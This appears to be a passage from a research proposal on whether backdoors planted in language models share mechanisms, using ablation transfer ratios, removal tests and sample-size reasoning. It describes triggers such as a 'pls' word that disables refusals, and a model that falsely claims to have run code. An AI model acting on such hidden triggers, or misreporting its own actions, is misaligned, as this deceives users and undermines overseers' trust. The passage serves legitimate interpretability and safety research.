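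The effect on any backdoor X is its ASR under a control ablation of equal size minus its ASR when A's component is gone. Call this E_A(X). The transfer ratio is the effect on the other backdoor divided by the effect on the source:

T(A→B) = E_A(B) / E_A(A)

A ratio of 0 means B doesn't need the component, and a ratio of 1 means B loses as many points as A.

| Tested behaviour | Control ablation | A's component removed | Effect |
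|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor A | 94% | 6% | 88 points |
| Backdoor B | 88% | 48% | 40 points |
| French on open request | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

T(A→B) is 40/88, or about 0.45, and the corresponding ratio for openly requested French is 2/88, or about 0.02. This would favour a shared backdoor mechanism, because the component matters to both backdoors but hardly at all to openly requested French. If openly requested French had fallen to 50%, its ratio would be about 0.51, and reuse would be the better explanation. If a harmless rule had a ratio of 0.45, the component would seem to serve conditional behaviour in general.

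The ratio becomes unreliable when the effect on the source is small, as the steering results of Mahmoud and colleagues show. Leaving out the password lock, dividing each feature's average mitigation on the four held-out backdoors by its average on the two remaining sources gives 0.09 for F3459, 0.50 for F25828 and 2.3 for F40485. The ratio for F40485 is high because the feature reduced its sources by only about 10% on average; it reduced the held-out backdoors by just 22%. A minimum effect on the source, such as 50 points, would exclude such cases. These ratios also lack a control ablation, so they aren't estimates of what the proposed study would find.

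### Removing A and testing B

The removal test starts with a copy of the base model that has two backdoors, A and B. The researcher trains it to respond normally to trigger A, then tests backdoor B. The two backdoors must have different behaviours and different forms of trigger, as 144 of the 240 ordered pairs in each base model do. Bouger and colleagues tried one pair with triggers of different forms, in one model.

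Two more copies of the model serve as controls. One trains on ordinary text, to measure how much the backdoors fade with further training alone. The other trains on normal answers to decoys with the same form as trigger A, to test whether the model learns to ignore that kind of trigger.

Stronger removal training transfers more, so the researcher should record B's ASR when A's first falls below 5%, rather than after a fixed number of steps. The transfer ratio can be used here too, with the ordinary-text copy as the control.

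As in the earlier removal experiments, if B survived, that wouldn't rule out a shared mechanism, because the training might only have cut trigger A's link to it. We would then need the exchange and ablation tests to determine whether the backdoors share a mechanism.

### How many backdoors are enough

With 100 test prompts, a measured rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

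or about 10 points. In the invented example, if the two measurements of backdoor B have independent errors, its 40-point effect has a margin of about 12 points. The transfer ratio could then be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.59, even before counting the error in A's effect. Using 1,000 prompts, as Bouger and colleagues did, cuts the margin to about a third.

Testing more prompts doesn't make up for having few backdoors. Eight backdoors give 8 · 7 = 56 ordered pairs but only eight independent units, because each backdoor appears in 14 of the pairs. If one backdoor is unusually hard to disable, as "BOB" was, all seven ratios measuring the effect on it will be low for the same reason.

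Suppose the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, and all of this variation comes from differences between backdoors. Treating the 56 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.3/√56, or 0.04. Treating only the eight backdoors as independent gives 0.3/√8, or 0.11, nearly three times as large. The analysis should therefore resample whole backdoors rather than pairs.

Even the full design has only four behaviours. Repeating them in more models shows whether the result holds across models, but not whether a fifth behaviour would follow the same pattern. This is the best reason to include backdoors from another team, preferably with behaviours that the first team didn't know about when it chose its components.

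Extra training seeds are probably less important. Szablewski and colleagues trained one family of models with three different data orders and found that the models differed much less between orders than between training methods. However, they could run this check for only one planted behaviour, and their tools had trouble reading it.

### Results that would support or refute each view

The researchers would have to fix thresholds in advance. The table treats a ratio of at least 0.5 as high and one below 0.1 as low. These values are arbitrary, but choosing them after seeing the results would be worse. Unlike the earlier qualitative predictions, these predictions refer to particular sets of pairs.

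| View | Exchange between copies | Transfer ratio | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-specific | Neither backdoor's behaviour appears | Low before the output stage, even for the same behaviour | High ratios among the 96 pairs with nothing in common, with unrelated abilities intact |
| Shared-mechanism | B's behaviour appears | High among the 96 pairs; low for open requests and harmless rules | Low ratios among the 96 pairs, or equally high ratios for open requests or harmless rules |
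| Reuse | A's behaviour appears | High for the same behaviour, with or without a trigger; low for other behaviours | The trigger still works after the model loses the components it needs for an open request |

To test the reuse view, a researcher has to choose the component using open requests for the behaviour and then test whether ablating it disables the backdoor, which reverses the usual order. A model may also have spare routes to a behaviour, as the larger Gaperon models do for French. A backdoor that survives the ablation therefore refutes the reuse view only if the ablation stops the model from producing the behaviour on request.

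A mixed result seems more likely than one that clearly favours either hypothesis. Backdoors that produce refusal or French might reuse circuits that models already have for those behaviours, while backdoors that produce the fixed sentence might rely on mechanisms specific to their triggers. Averaging over behaviours would then give a moderate transfer ratio that describes none of them, so the researchers should report each column of the design separately.

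### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

Many researchers study planted behaviours because they worry about hidden behaviours that nobody planted. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for studying planted ones instead, which is that with natural misalignment, the truth is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control. With a planted backdoor, the researcher knows the trigger and can train a matching model without it.

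The way a behaviour gets into a model affects what researchers find there. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours in models with about a billion parameters, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. They used seven training methods and matched how often the behaviours appeared in the resulting models. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the planted behaviour 41% of the time in the directly trained models and 16% in models distilled from them. The figure was 11% when the researchers worked the behaviour into the data for the model's normal DPO stage, which is closer to how such a behaviour might arise by accident.

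Adding unrelated training data didn't reliably hide the behaviours. In eight comparisons, the oracles did substantially worse with the added data in two, substantially better in two and about the same in four. This contrasts with the earlier finding that even a little unrelated text greatly weakens the traces of narrow fine-tuning, so mixing in ordinary data isn't enough to make a planted behaviour realistic.

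Planting a rule can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 publicly released models with planted decision rules and found that they kept 86% of the original model's score for chat quality. In another 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that scored higher for general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Damage can therefore hide a mechanism, so failing to find one in a damaged model is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues recommend checking chat quality, knowledge, and how natural the model's reasoning and activations are, as well as the planted behaviour.

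Some findings carry over from planted to natural behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with fewer updated parameters than a model without it. In four of five models with planted behaviours, updating 5% of the parameters brought out the hidden behaviour about as well as updating all of them.

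They then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it didn't run, a behaviour nobody is known to have planted. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, the model reached 64% of the score it got with all of them. It reached 0% for two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs. These results show that planted and natural behaviours can both be easy to bring out, but not that they use the same components.

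A researcher could test that directly with the transfer ratio. They would plant several backdoors in the same Qwen model, use those backdoors to choose a component, and ablate that component on the prompts that make the model invent code execution. A high ratio, with the usual controls, would be good evidence that planted backdoors are a useful proxy for at least this natural behaviour.

Without such a test, negative results from planted backdoors are probably more informative than positive ones. Backdoors from one laboratory have extra reasons to look alike, such as a common training recipe, so if they share a mechanism, the recipe may be responsible. If they have separate mechanisms despite these similarities, a single mechanism is unlikely to cover natural behaviours too. This argument isn't conclusive, because natural behaviours could have common causes of their own in pretraining.

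### Existing collections that could host the study

Mahmoud and colleagues did not release their backdoored models, so other researchers would have to retrain them to add the missing controls. Several public collections of models cover parts of the experimental design. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B spanning 14 hidden behaviours, as well as smaller Qwen models.

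| Collection | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ToxScreen (Hughes and colleagues) | Word, date and style triggers, six models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, clean controls | A range of planting methods, language switches, fixed sentences, several backdoors in one model |
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Every behaviour planted in two ways, each followed by two kinds of training against confessing it | Precise triggers for most behaviours |
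| The Model Organism Lottery (Szablewski and colleagues) | Seven training methods and two base models, with matched behaviour rates | Larger models, triggers other than topics |
| Gaperon and its autoencoders (Antoun and colleagues) | Two backdoors from pretraining, with a circuit already traced for one | Different kinds of behaviour and trigger |

AuditBench would be a good source of models made by another team. Kane and colleagues already used seven of its Qwen models this way, choosing them by preregistered criteria. AuditBench's results also confirm that the planting method matters. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped an AI auditor somewhat when the model had been trained on documents describing the behaviour and had received the weaker kind of training against confessing, but they made almost no difference when the model had been trained on example conversations.

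Researchers could run a first version of the ablation test on ToxScreen without creating any new backdoors. They could choose a component in a Llama-3.1-8B model that stops refusing after the word "pls", then test the same component in other copies that respond to a date or a style, or whose backdoors have a different objective. The main precaution is to check that the triggers are separate. One of the Llama backdoors was meant to respond to names for Joe Biden, but it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%.
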